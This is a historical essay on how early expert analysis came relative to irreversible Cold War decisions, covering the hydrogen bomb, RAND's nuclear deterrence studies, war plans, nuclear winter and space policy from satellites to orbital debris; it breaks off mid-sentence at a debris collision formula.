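The commission told President Truman in a memorandum that it could not settle the matter itself (State Department, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Truman's last meeting with his advisers on the question took about seven minutes. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950) had ordered a staff study of the hydrogen bomb and international control in autumn 1949, and printed it in 1950.

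Truman was committing the country to a weapon that nobody knew how to make. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that in August 1950 it was still impossible to say whether any such weapon was feasible. A workable design came in 1951, and the United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that used some fusion, and in 1955 it tested a true equivalent of the American device.

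Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, a quarter of a century after the decision, that the committee had been basically right. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness. Sakharov's testimony makes it unlikely that restraint would have stopped the Soviet programme, but it does not refute the committee's main point, that the United States could safely wait.

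The committee gave its expert advice three months before the decision. The president's advisers argued over it at length, and Truman heard the case before rejecting it.

### RAND and the bomber bases

RAND, in Santa Monica, California, began in 1946 as an Air Force research project and became an independent non-profit institute in 1948. Its first report was a study of satellites. RAND employed economists and mathematicians as well as engineers. The Air Force paid for their work and received the results, but they had unusual freedom to change the questions they were asked.

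The best-known example began in the summer of 1951, when the Air Staff wanted help choosing overseas bases for its bombers. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, led the study. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared ways of basing the bomber force of 1956 to 1961. The obvious approach, finding the cheapest way to get bombers to their targets, favoured bases near the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter and colleagues also counted the bombers that the Air Force would lose on the ground. The Soviet Union could easily attack nearby bases with little warning, so the cheapest bases might leave very few bombers to send.

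In 1952 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked RAND to speed up the study. The team finished in 1953 and briefed officers throughout the Air Staff and at several commands. That September an Air Staff committee wrote its own analysis of the findings. In the early 1950s the Air Force decided to bring many bombers back to the United States and to use overseas bases mainly for refuelling. The full report is dated April 1954, after much of the persuading had been done.

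RAND's analysts then turned to missiles. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) argued in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences planned for American bombers would be useless against an intercontinental missile that arrived with essentially no warning. The Soviet Union first tested such a missile three years later.

RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) proposed about fifty measures, including wider radar cover, faster evacuation, shelters and spare airfields. Together they would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence. The analysts objected to official war games in which a Soviet attack devastated the country but left the bombers able to retaliate. The designers of these games had assumed good warning and had often sent the attackers straight into the strongest American defences. To avoid exaggerating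 the threat, RAND mostly used Soviet strengths below the intelligence estimates and favourable assumptions about American performance, and still found that a surprise attack could prevent sizeable retaliation.

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, brought the argument to the public. Wohlstetter argued that a force deters only if it can strike back after an attack, while many writers assumed that peace followed automatically once both sides had hydrogen bombs. To strike back, a force must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered. Adding unprotected bombers was a poor way to meet these requirements, because one missile costing about $16 million might destroy a squadron that could cost half a billion dollars over five years.

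### A worked example of first-strike stability

Suppose a country spreads 400 bombers evenly over its bases. Each enemy warhead aimed at a base has a probability *p* of destroying it and every bomber there. If the enemy aims *m* warheads at each base, and the warheads succeed or fail independently, a base survives with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. The expected number of surviving bombers is therefore 400(1 − *p*)^*m*.

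| Warheads per base | Survivors if *p* = 0.8 | Survivors if *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 280 |
| 2 | 16 | 196 |
| 3 | 3 | 137 |
| 4 | fewer than 1 | 96 |

If each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target base, two warheads per base leave 16 of 400 bombers. Doubling the fleet to 800 on the same bases leaves only 32, and a third warhead per base cuts that to about 6. If shelters and better warning instead cut the chance to 30%, 196 of the original 400 survive two warheads per base, and the attacker needs nine per base to reduce them to 16. This is why RAND's analysts kept telling the Air Force that the size of an unprotected force was the wrong thing to measure.

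Suppose that two hostile countries each have such a fleet and enough warheads to aim two at every enemy base. If *p* is 0.8 for both, whichever strikes first faces 16 bombers instead of 400. In a crisis, each has a strong reason to attack even if neither wants a war, and each knows that the other has the same reason. If *p* is 0.3, 196 bombers survive a first strike, so there is much less to gain by striking first. Strategists call the second situation stable. Each country is therefore safer if its enemy's bombers, like its own, are hard to destroy, which military planners had little reason to believe before nuclear weapons.

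The surviving bombers must still clear the last four hurdles. If a bomber has a 70 per cent chance of clearing each one, about 47 of the 196 succeed, but only about 4 of the 16.

Wohlstetter used a similar calculation to rebut the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Even with the bombers in very strong shelters in ten separate places, Wohlstetter put the chance of one surviving at about one in a million. With a thousand missiles aimed at each shelter, the formula gives that result if each missile has only a 1.4 per cent chance of success.

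The model's result depends on *p*, which nobody could measure, and secrecy made the problem worse for outsiders. In 1956 the British physicist Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate with wartime experience of military analysis, made a reassuring argument based partly on the belief that hydrogen bombs would probably not fit on long-range missiles, but they did. Wohlstetter's fears for the early 1960s also proved too pessimistic, since by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. The model's logic was sound, but nobody could use it to determine how delicate the actual balance was.

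### Schelling and Kahn

The economist Thomas Schelling, who spent time at RAND and then taught at Harvard, took up Wohlstetter's account of stability and asked how two enemies might preserve that stability together. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that the weapons themselves might produce a war that neither side wanted. Enemies therefore had a common interest in having forces that could survive an attack and in avoiding accidents and misunderstandings.

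Fifteen years after the first atomic bombs, analysts had studied accidents surprisingly little. Schelling (1960) observed in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how an accidental war might start.

Schelling's other main subject was commitment. A threat to start a nuclear war over a distant city is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling looked for ways to make such threats believable. One is to give up the option of backing down. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet army, but the deaths of its soldiers would have made it very difficult for the United States to stay out of the war. Another way is what Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never deliberately choose a nuclear war might still take a step that could lead to one, and the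 enemy might give way rather than share the risk.

These ideas reached President John F. Kennedy in July 1961, when he took a paper by Schelling to read over a weekend as the Soviet Union pressed the Western powers over Berlin. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the paper advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons at all, it should use them mainly to send a message about risk rather than to destroy targets. Kennedy's national security adviser noted that the paper had made a "deep impression". Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, saw that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until one side decided to stop sending messages and strike with everything.

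The Berlin paper is in tension with Schelling's work on arms control. The stability argument calls for reducing the risk that a crisis will escalate out of control, while the theory of commitment uses that risk for bargaining. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* also traces a line from Schelling's ideas to the American bombing of North Vietnam, which officials designed as graduated pressure. The bombing failed to change Hanoi's behaviour even though, in this case at least, strategic ideas had influenced policy.

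Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, asked what would happen if deterrence failed. By 1960 he had spent eleven years on weapons and strategy and had advised the government on civil defence. In *On Thermonuclear War*, published that year, he tabulated possible wars, from 2 million American dead with economic recovery in a year to 160 million dead with recovery in a century. Critics found the exercise monstrous. Kahn argued that these outcomes differed enormously, and that a government that refused to think about them could do nothing to make the less terrible ones more likely.

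### The arsenal and the war plan

The American stockpile grew from 299 warheads in 1950 to 2,422 in 1955 and 18,638 in 1960, and peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to figures the Defense Department released in 2010. By the end of 1960, when the classic books on deterrence and arms control were just appearing, the stockpile had reached about 60 per cent of its peak size.

Truman had approved three large expansions of production between 1949 and 1952, and the new plants went on producing for years. The historian David Alan Rosenberg described in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) how military planning absorbed the output. Better intelligence revealed more targets, which justified more weapons, and planners who insisted on near-certain destruction assigned several weapons to the same place. President Eisenhower worried about the growth but did not stop it.

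RAND's best-known studies did not address how large the nuclear force should be. In 1956 RAND said it had not tried to find the best size for the bomber force, only the best way to spend whatever budget the government chose. Around 1958 Navy analysts argued that a modest number of submarine missiles would be enough to deter an attack, but the Navy owned the submarines, so its rivals could easily dismiss the argument as salesmanship.

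RAND's readers could also draw the opposite lesson from its work. In 1959 Air Force Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* used Wohlstetter's argument to conclude that American strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal". Wohlstetter had warned that deterrence would be hard, but he had also called it a mistake to confuse deterrence with outmatching the enemy's striking force.

In August 1960 the government set up a joint staff in Omaha to merge the separate nuclear plans of the Air Force and Navy. It produced the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, SIOP-62, which the military chiefs approved in December. As Rosenberg described it, the plan called for one massive blow against nuclear forces, centres of government and cities across the Soviet Union, China and their allies. With enough warning, American forces would have launched more than 3,200 weapons at about a thousand aiming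 points. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, visited Omaha that November and reported that the plan would cause far more destruction than any purpose required. The report frightened Eisenhower, but he left the plan in place for the next president.

SIOP-62 gave the president almost no way to limit a nuclear war once it had begun. Brodie, who had joined RAND, and several colleagues had been arguing since the early 1950s for holding back attacks on cities, so that the enemy would still have something to lose. They had done the analysis about eight years before SIOP-62, for the military service that dominated the planning, but it had hardly any effect on the plan.

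Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, brought RAND analysts into the Pentagon and ordered a more flexible plan, which took effect in 1962 but may have changed little. Gavin (2020) reports in *How Dangerous?* that James Schlesinger, a later defence secretary, examined the war plans in the 1970s and was stunned to find that they still called for the rigid, massive attack everyone thought Kennedy had discarded. The NATO commander responsible for putting "flexible response" into practice had banned the phrase at his headquarters because so few of his staff knew what it meant.

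### Locks, a hotline and treaties

The United States began stationing nuclear weapons in Europe in 1954, and some later sat on allied aircraft with little more than an American sentry to prevent their use. In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at RAND studied the danger of accidental or unauthorised explosions and recommended safeguards including coded locks. Kennedy ordered these locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962. But they could also stop a legitimate launch, and Brodie had wanted the commander of the retaliatory force to be able to act alone if the government was dead.

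The hotline between Washington and Moscow followed in June 1963. Schelling had led an official study group that recommended such a link in 1961, but the two governments built it only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when urgent messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. Two months after the hotline agreement, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

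The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons had different origins. For years most American officials had thought the spread regrettable but unstoppable, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk even suggested arming friendly countries such as India and Japan. After China's first test in October 1964, President Lyndon Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to reconsider the policy. The committee compared options that ranged from attacking new nuclear powers to helping them, and recommended making prevention a much higher priority. Its few months of analysis changed American policy. Johnson personally pushed the change through, and Gavin credits the change with preparing the way for the treaty.

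In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit long-range missile launchers and to restrict defences against missiles. The treaty closely reflected the reasoning that defences make striking first more attractive. No defence could stop the 400 bombers discussed earlier, but a mediocre one might stop the 16 that survived a first strike.

President Richard Nixon signed the treaty but did not believe the reasoning behind it. He wanted superiority and accepted limits partly because Congress and the war in Vietnam restricted what the country could spend. Both sides then competed in accuracy, stealth and speed, which the treaties largely did not restrict. Gavin concludes in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* that the superpowers did not consistently seek stability.

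### Nuclear winter

In 1942 the atomic scientists checked whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but nobody checked whether smoke from a nuclear war might darken it until 1982, fifteen years after the stockpile peaked. That year the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that fires after a nuclear war could produce enough smoke to block much of the sunlight. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the first model of what this would do to the climate. They found that smoke and dust from a large war could bring inland temperatures well below freezing for weeks or months, even in summer. They also found that burning cities with 100 megatons of weapons, a small fraction of the world's total, might be enough to cause this.

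More detailed models in the later 1980s produced milder cooling, while several since 2007 have produced long-lasting cooling. Scientists still disagree about how much soot would rise and how long it would stay in the atmosphere. But even moderate cooling would ruin harvests in countries that took no part in the war. It also undermines the older estimates of survival, because Kahn's table of recovery times and Wohlstetter's comparison of fifty million survivors with a hundred and twenty million both left out the effect of smoke on food.

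The delay had some innocent causes. Useful climate models appeared only in the late 1960s, and two unrelated discoveries helped to prompt the research: a dust storm that cooled the surface of Mars in 1971, and evidence in 1980 that dust from an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. But it was well known that Hiroshima had burned. Lynn Eden, in *Whole World on Fire* (2004), found that American planners had for decades left fire out of their damage calculations, because their organisations had built up expertise in blast and considered fire too unpredictable. With fire left out, research on its smoke was unlikely.

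### The dispute over influence

Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) is the best-known account that gives the strategists a large role. Kaplan followed Brodie, Wohlstetter, Kahn and their colleagues from RAND into McNamara's Pentagon and showed their ideas appearing in speeches, budgets and war plans, but concluded that they had failed to bring rational order to nuclear war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg also treats their ideas as a real influence on policy, but criticises the strategists for neglecting politics and history. They tended to explain wars by military technology, treating Pearl Harbor as an attack without a political background and the First World War as the result of mobilisation timetables.

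Bruce Kuklick, another historian, thinks the strategists' ideas "had little causal impact". Gavin largely agrees in *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), which calls the familiar story about them overstated at best. He argues that if officials had accepted the theory of deterrence, they would have settled for a modest force that could survive an attack. Instead, they built an enormous one and kept looking for an advantage. His explanation is that the United States also wanted its weapons to protect distant allies, which it had promised to defend partly so that West Germany and others would not build their own bombs. A small force suited only to retaliation would have made that promise hard to believe.

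Both accounts have good evidence because they focus on different decisions. RAND clearly influenced where bombers were based. The Air Force had asked that question, and the answer protected its own aircraft for about a twentieth of its planned spending. The strategists had much less effect on the number of weapons and the choice of targets, where their advice threatened budgets, missions or promises to allies. Kuklick's view is therefore too sweeping on basing but fits the decisions about weapons and targets well. The size of the arsenal mattered far more to how destructive a war would have been than the location of the bombers, so the doubters have the stronger case on the more important decisions.

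### The four dates

Several decisions in this period were hard to reverse, and they were made many years apart. For the size of the arsenal, the table uses January 1952, when Truman approved the last of the three expansions. It uses the same date for climate, because the plants from those expansions produced the weapons that made a nuclear winter possible. Brodie's 1946 essay is the first warning about both vulnerable forces and the limited value of extra bombs.

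| Key decision | First warning | Start of organised analysis | Lead or lag | First action on the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, January 1950 | September 1945 | October 1949 | Lead of 3 months | None; Truman rejected the advice |
| Size of the arsenal, January 1952 | 1946 | About 1958 | Lag of about 6 years | 1964, when McNamara capped land-based missiles |
| Climate effects of that arsenal, January 1952 | 1982 | 1983 | Lag of about 31 years | None clearly traceable |
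| Basing of bombers, about 1953 | 1946 | Summer 1951 | Lead of about 2 years | About 1953 |
| Weapons in Europe without coded locks, 1954 | 1958 | 1958 | Lag of 4 years | June 1962 |
| SIOP-62, December 1960 | Early 1950s | Early 1950s | Lead of about 8 years | 1962, with doubtful effect |

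## Spaceflight, 1946 to the present: early law, late attention to debris

RAND studied satellites five years before it studied bomber bases. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first object put into orbit, in October 1957, and people first walked on the Moon in July 1969. Cotton-Barratt's comparison concerns the Moon landing. It holds if people had become much better at thinking about space strategy before the landing, and it supports deferral more strongly if they had also done that thinking by then.

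### Satellites on paper

In March 1946 the US Navy proposed that the armed services develop a satellite together. Major General Curtis LeMay, who directed research for the Army Air Forces, considered space an extension of the air and gave RAND three weeks to produce a separate study. RAND was then part of the Douglas Aircraft Company, which assigned fifty of its best scientists and engineers to it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The study, *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946), concluded that engineers could begin designing a satellite with existing technology.

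The engineers ruled out using a satellite to carry weapons but thought it could help with weather forecasting, reconnaissance and military communications, according to the historian R. Cargill Hall in *Origins of U.S. Space Policy*. Nine months later James Lipp, the head of RAND's missile division, asked readers to imagine the "consternation and admiration" Americans would feel if another nation turned out to have launched a satellite first. Americans reacted much that way when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, more than ten years later.

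An even earlier warning came in January 1946, when the physicist Louis Ridenour, who soon contributed to the RAND study, published a short play in *Fortune*. It takes place in an underground command post some years after every industrial country has learned to make atomic bombs. About 5,400 bombs orbit the Earth, 2,000 of them American. If one falls, radar cannot show whose it was, so the officers on duty must work out from political reports which country to destroy.

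In March 1948 a group of civilian scientists advising the Defense Department agreed that a satellite was feasible, but found no military or scientific use that justified the cost. They recommended putting off construction and moving all further studies to RAND, where a small group was paid to continue them. In January 1949 RAND held a conference on the psychological effects of unconventional weapons, which surveyed the likely political effects of satellites. Brodie took part.

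In October 1950 RAND's Paul Kecskemeti wrote a paper on those political effects. The United States badly needed information about the Soviet Union, and a satellite could provide it. But according to Gallagher and Steinbruner's summary in *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, Kecskemeti argued that spy satellites could not stay secret for long and that Soviet leaders would see them as a grave violation of sovereignty. At first the satellites would fly too high to shoot down, so the Soviet government could respond only with protests, attacks on ground stations or total war. Kecskemeti therefore thought that preparing world opinion would matter as much as building the satellite. He also hoped, too optimistically, that Soviet leaders might become more cooperative once they lost their secrecy.

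Other officials were less curious. The CIA's *RAND Report*, a set of comments on a RAND satellite study, concedes that flying over a country might breach its neutrality. It leaves the psychological effects for others to evaluate and recommends not starting the project yet.

### A satellite to set a precedent

A country controls the air above its territory, and an aircraft that enters without permission breaks international law. In the early 1950s, no rule set how high that control extended. A satellite cannot steer around a country as an aircraft can, so a government that wanted to spy with satellites needed other countries to accept that orbit was open to everyone.

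President Eisenhower wanted reconnaissance satellites because he feared a surprise nuclear attack and knew very little about Soviet forces. RAND's engineering work included *Utility of a Satellite Vehicle for Reconnaissance* (Lipp, Salter and Wehner, 1951), which studied a satellite that would send television pictures to the ground. By 1954 RAND was predicting 30 million pictures a year. In February 1955 a panel on surprise attack, chaired by James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended launching a small scientific satellite first, to establish what officials called "freedom of space".

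Donald Quarles, an assistant secretary of defence, turned this into a policy, NSC 5520, dated 20 May 1955. The National Security Council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957) includes most of its text. NSC 5520 proposed launching a satellite of 5 to 10 pounds by 1958 as part of the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide programme of research on the Earth. The satellite would "provide a test of the principle" of freedom of space, and the government was to avoid implying that it needed prior consent from the countries the satellite passed over. The policy also warned that the first country to launch a satellite would gain considerable prestige, especially if that country was the Soviet Union. The council endorsed it on 26 May and Eisenhower approved it the next day. When the White House announced the satellite in July, *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (1955)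 presented it as a contribution to science.

Historians disagree about who deserves the credit. The Space Review's *Tinker, tailor, satellite, spy* credits Richard Bissell, a CIA official who later managed spy planes and satellites, while Hall treats Quarles as the architect. Kecskemeti had described the problem about five years before either of them acted on it. Historians also disagree about how much the overflight motive mattered compared with science and prestige, but the uncensored text of NSC 5520, released in the 1990s, confirms that intelligence was one of the reasons for the satellite.

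The precedent affected what the armed forces could build. In November 1956 Quarles, by then secretary of the Air Force, forbade his officers to build even a mock-up of their reconnaissance satellite without his permission, because no military satellite was to reach orbit before a scientific one. The analysis behind this policy had reached the president but not the generals, and few of Quarles's officers knew the reason for it. When General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile programme, gave a speech about space in February 1957, he received orders the next day not to use the word "space" again.

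### Sputnik, as predicted

The launch of Sputnik on 4 October 1957 tested the prediction that countries would tolerate a satellite overhead, and none protested. Four days later Quarles told Eisenhower that the Soviets had "done us a good turn, unintentionally" by establishing freedom of space, and Eisenhower immediately asked about a reconnaissance satellite. On 10 October Eisenhower reaffirmed the existing programme to the council. A week later, Air Force officers briefed Quarles on satellites that could carry nuclear weapons, and he told them to stop planning for such satellites. LeMay objected that the Soviet Union might build them anyway, but Quarles refused to change his mind.

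The second prediction, which Lipp made in 1947 and the council repeated in 1955, was that losing the race would hurt the United States. In July 1957 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told Quarles that the Soviet Union would try to be first and could probably launch that year. Officials drafted a statement to use if it succeeded. But the administration had deliberately played satellites down, and Hall concludes that it underestimated the shock of a Soviet launch. Senator Lyndon Johnson called Sputnik a greater challenge than Pearl Harbor. Within a year the United States had a civilian space agency, the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA).

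The same people read both parts of the analysis, but they acted only on its legal advice and not on its warning about prestige. The legal advice suited Eisenhower, who wanted spy satellites. Acting on the warning would have meant hurrying a programme he thought sensibly paced and spending more on a satellite whose cost had already risen from $20 million to about $100 million. His surprise at the public reaction suggests that he had not taken the risk to prestige very seriously, though he could have known about it and accepted it.

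The legal gain lasted. In 1959 a United Nations committee accepted that spacecraft on peaceful missions could pass over any country. After Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane in May 1960, Nikita Khrushchev told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that he objected to aircraft, not satellites. Gallagher and Steinbruner point out that Soviet officials elsewhere denounced both at first.

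### Five weeks to choose the Moon

NASA's engineers began discussing a Moon landing in May 1959, according to the historian John Logsdon's *Project Apollo*. By December a landing was a long-range goal for after 1970. Eisenhower asked his science advisers to examine the idea, and in December 1960 a committee under the chemist Donald Hornig estimated that a spacecraft able to fly around the Moon would cost $8 billion and a landing another $26 to $38 billion. The committee attributed the wish to send people partly to "emotional compulsions and national aspirations", which it thought could not be discussed on technical grounds. When someone compared the project to Queen Isabella's support for Columbus, Eisenhower said he was not about to hock his jewels.

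John Kennedy received similar advice before he took office. Richard Neustadt, a Harvard professor, asked him what share of the government's resources should go to space travel, for how many years, and whether the country should leave a race it was losing. In March 1961 Kennedy declined to restore the money for Apollo, NASA's next spacecraft, and expected to return to the subject at the end of the year.

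On 12 April 1961 the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit. Two days later Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy head, told President Kennedy that catching up might take an effort like the Manhattan Project and cost as much as $40 billion. According to *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*, Kennedy found an estimate of more than $20 billion too high and put off a decision. Then the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs collapsed. On 20 April Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson, in *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), whether any space programme "promises dramatic results in which we could win".

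Johnson's advisers compared the options quickly and quite well. Dryden, in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, saw no chance of being first with an orbiting laboratory for several people, because Soviet flights had already shown the necessary ability. He saw some chance of being first to send people around the Moon. Von Braun (1961), in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*, gave the country "an excellent chance" of landing on the Moon first, because a landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had, so both countries would have to start almost from the beginning. Brooks (1961), chairman of the House space committee, stressed prestige in *Recommendations re the National Space Program*.

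The first target date was 1967, perhaps because Americans expected the Soviet Union to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution with a spectacular feat in space. *The NASA Position* records that the agency asked for the end of the decade instead, which gave it two more years to solve problems. Kennedy announced the goal to Congress on 25 May, thirty-five days after his memorandum.

The technical analysis was sound. A working group at NASA had reported in February that a landing needed no new invention and could happen between 1968 and 1971. Apollo cost about $25 billion, far more than the group's estimate of $7 billion but less than Dryden's figure of $40 billion. But the advisers wrote far more about whether the United States could win than about Neustadt's question of how much winning was worth, or what the country would do with its rockets and factories afterwards. NASA stopped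 ordering Moon rockets in 1968, before the first landing.

This history doesn't fit the Moon remark well. By 1961 the United States had RAND, a space agency, a presidential science committee and two years of studies, yet it chose its largest civilian space project in five weeks, under pressure from two humiliations. The president used some of this expertise, but only after he had narrowed the question to how to beat the Soviet Union.

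### Microbes on the way out and on the way back

A rocket that hits another world may carry bacteria from Earth. If they grow there, scientists may never learn whether the place had life of its own. The biologist Joshua Lederberg began warning about this weeks after Sputnik. Over dinner in Calcutta during a lunar eclipse in November 1957, he and the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane wondered whether the Soviet Union might mark the anniversary of its revolution with an explosion on the Moon. Lederberg then wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences, which in February 1958 urged scientists to plan lunar and planetary research so as to avoid contamination. An international committee drafted a code of conduct that year. The international Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), founded in October 1958, took over the work, now called planetary protection.

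Organised analysis began more than a year before the Soviet Luna 2 became the first spacecraft to strike the Moon, in September 1959. One respected scientist had raised a question that few people had reason to resist, and a network of scientific academies already existed to take it up.

Precautions soon became expensive. NASA baked some of its early Ranger Moon probes to kill microbes, and engineers suspected the heat of causing failures, so the agency relaxed the rule for the Moon and kept stricter ones for Mars. It needed some way to decide how clean was clean enough. Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman supplied one in *Spacecraft Sterilization Standards and Contamination of Mars* (1965). In the form that NASA later used, their method multiplies six factors:

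*P* = *N* × *R* × *S* × *I* × *L* × *G*

*N* is the number of microbes on the spacecraft at the start, and *R* is the fraction that survive sterilisation and the journey. *S* is the chance that a microbe survives conditions on the surface, *I* the chance that the spacecraft reaches the planet, *L* the chance that the microbe gets loose from the hardware, and *G* the chance that it then grows. The product is the expected number of microbes that grow on the planet, which, when small, nearly equals the probability that at least one does. By the late 1960s COSPAR wanted the total chance of contaminating a planet, over the whole period of biological exploration, to stay below one in a thousand.

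Suppose a Mars lander starts with 300,000 hardy spores and baking kills all but one in 10,000 of them, leaving 30. These numbers are close to those of NASA's Viking landers of 1976. The other values are invented. *S* and *L* are each one in ten, *I* is 1 because the lander is meant to arrive, and *G* is one in a million. Then *P* is 30 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.000001, or about three in ten million, which is far below the limit. If *G* is one in a hundred instead, *P* is three in a thousand, which exceeds the limit for all missions combined. *P* is also three in a thousand if *G* stays at one in a million but the lander isn't baked.

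Nobody could measure *G*, and expert estimates of it for Mars fell by many orders of magnitude between the early 1960s and the late 1970s. The formula usefully forced people to state their assumptions, but it also let an agency pass the test by becoming more confident that nothing could grow.

The opposite danger was that astronauts might bring something harmful home. The academy's Space Science Board held a conference on it in July 1964, five years before the landing, and NASA built a laboratory in Houston to isolate the crew and their samples. In *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?* (2023), the historian Dagomar Degroot found that the laboratory's sealed cabinets and sterilising equipment cracked, leaked or flooded, and that twenty-four workers had to be quarantined after exposure to lunar material from Apollo 11. Containment had already failed before the crew reached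 Houston, because they opened their capsule in the Pacific and climbed into a raft. Degroot also found that officials knew containment would probably fail but reassured the public anyway, and he judged that the quarantine looked successful only because there was nothing to contain.

The officials had a case because most scientists thought life on the Moon extremely unlikely, and keeping the astronauts sealed in a hot, rolling capsule would have put them in real danger. But the harm from releasing lunar organisms might have been unlimited, and the people weighing that risk also had a deadline to meet. The atomic scientists of 1942 had a similar conflict of interest when they checked whether a bomb could ignite the air. They produced a calculation that others could later repeat, whereas NASA's precautions depended on equipment that its own staff did not trust.

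### The Outer Space Treaty

Lawyers started early too. In 1952 Oscar Schachter, a legal official at the United Nations, asked in the magazine *Collier's* who owned the universe and suggested treating space like the high seas. *International Political Implications of Activities in Outer Space* (Goldsen, 1960) reports on another RAND conference, held in October 1959, where participants discussed problems from the near future to "1984 and beyond". In December 1961 the UN General Assembly declared that no country could claim a celestial body, and in 1963 it endorsed American and Soviet promises to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

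The Outer Space Treaty of January 1967 made these principles binding two and a half years before the landing. Countries may explore and use space without asking permission, but none may claim the Moon or any other body as territory. The American flag that Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin planted in July 1969 therefore had no legal effect on who owned the Moon. Countries may not place nuclear weapons in orbit or use celestial bodies for military purposes. They must avoid harmful contamination and are liable for damage their spacecraft cause to other parties. Gallagher and Steinbruner describe the treaty as a bargain in which the United States gained a legal right to its reconnaissance satellites and accepted, at Brazil's suggestion, that space activity should benefit every country.

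The treaty does not define where airspace ends, and it allows conventional weapons in orbit and most weapons against satellites. It also does not settle whether a company that digs up lunar ice owns it. A further treaty, the Moon Agreement of 1979, postponed the rules on mining. Countries would set up an international system for resources just before mining became feasible, when they would know more about it.

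Fewer than twenty countries have ratified that agreement, and none of the leading space powers is among them. In 2015 the United States passed a law giving its citizens the right to own what they extract, and Luxembourg followed in 2017. Since 2020 more than fifty countries have signed the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles that treat mining as compatible with the 1967 treaty. The governments that wanted to mine thus answered the deferred question themselves. The drafters had expected countries to deliberate on it jointly, but they set no date for this and made nobody responsible for starting it.

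By July 1969, most of Cotton-Barratt's prediction had come true. People had thought a great deal about space, and some of that thinking was good and had changed law and policy. But this record supports deferral less than it first appears to, for two reasons. Governments paid for much of the work because they feared a nuclear attack, so the Cold War was a big reason it came early. The Moon landing was also only one of the deadlines. Other hard-to-reverse choices about space were made years earlier, and some went badly.

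### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The electromagnetic pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. The explosion also filled the Earth's magnetic field with fast electrons, which circled the planet and damaged the solar cells and electronics of satellites passing through them. At least six satellites failed in the following months, among them Britain's first, Ariel 1, and the American communications satellite Telstar, launched the day after the test.

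Scientists had considered this danger before Starfish Prime. The physicist Nicholas Christofilos suggested in 1957 that Earth's magnetic field would trap electrons from a nuclear explosion, and three small secret tests in 1958 showed that it did. The electrons from those tests faded within weeks. Government advisers expected the new radiation from Starfish Prime to be minor and brief, but some of it lasted for years. Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that the outcome had contradicted all the predictions.

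Foreign astronomers had objected beforehand, but they could not check calculations that depended on secret data. As with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, the experts had considered the right effect but misjudged its size. Correction came fairly quickly with the test ban of August 1963, which also covered space, though fallout on the ground was the main reason for it. Gallagher and Steinbruner add that American planners lost interest in using nuclear weapons against satellites once they learned that an explosion would damage American ones too. They attribute this damage to the electromagnetic pulse, although trapped electrons did most of the lasting harm in 1962.

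### Debris

In June 1961 an American rocket stage exploded in orbit and scattered about 300 trackable pieces, more than everything else then circling the Earth. Radar crews catalogued the fragments, but nobody published a full model of what would happen as such pieces accumulated until 1978.

Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA did so in *Collision Frequency of Artificial Satellites* (1978). They adapted methods that astronomers used for asteroids. If *N* objects move at random through a region of volume *V*, and each pair passes at a typical speed *v* and collides if one enters the other's target area *σ*, the number of collisions in a given time is about:

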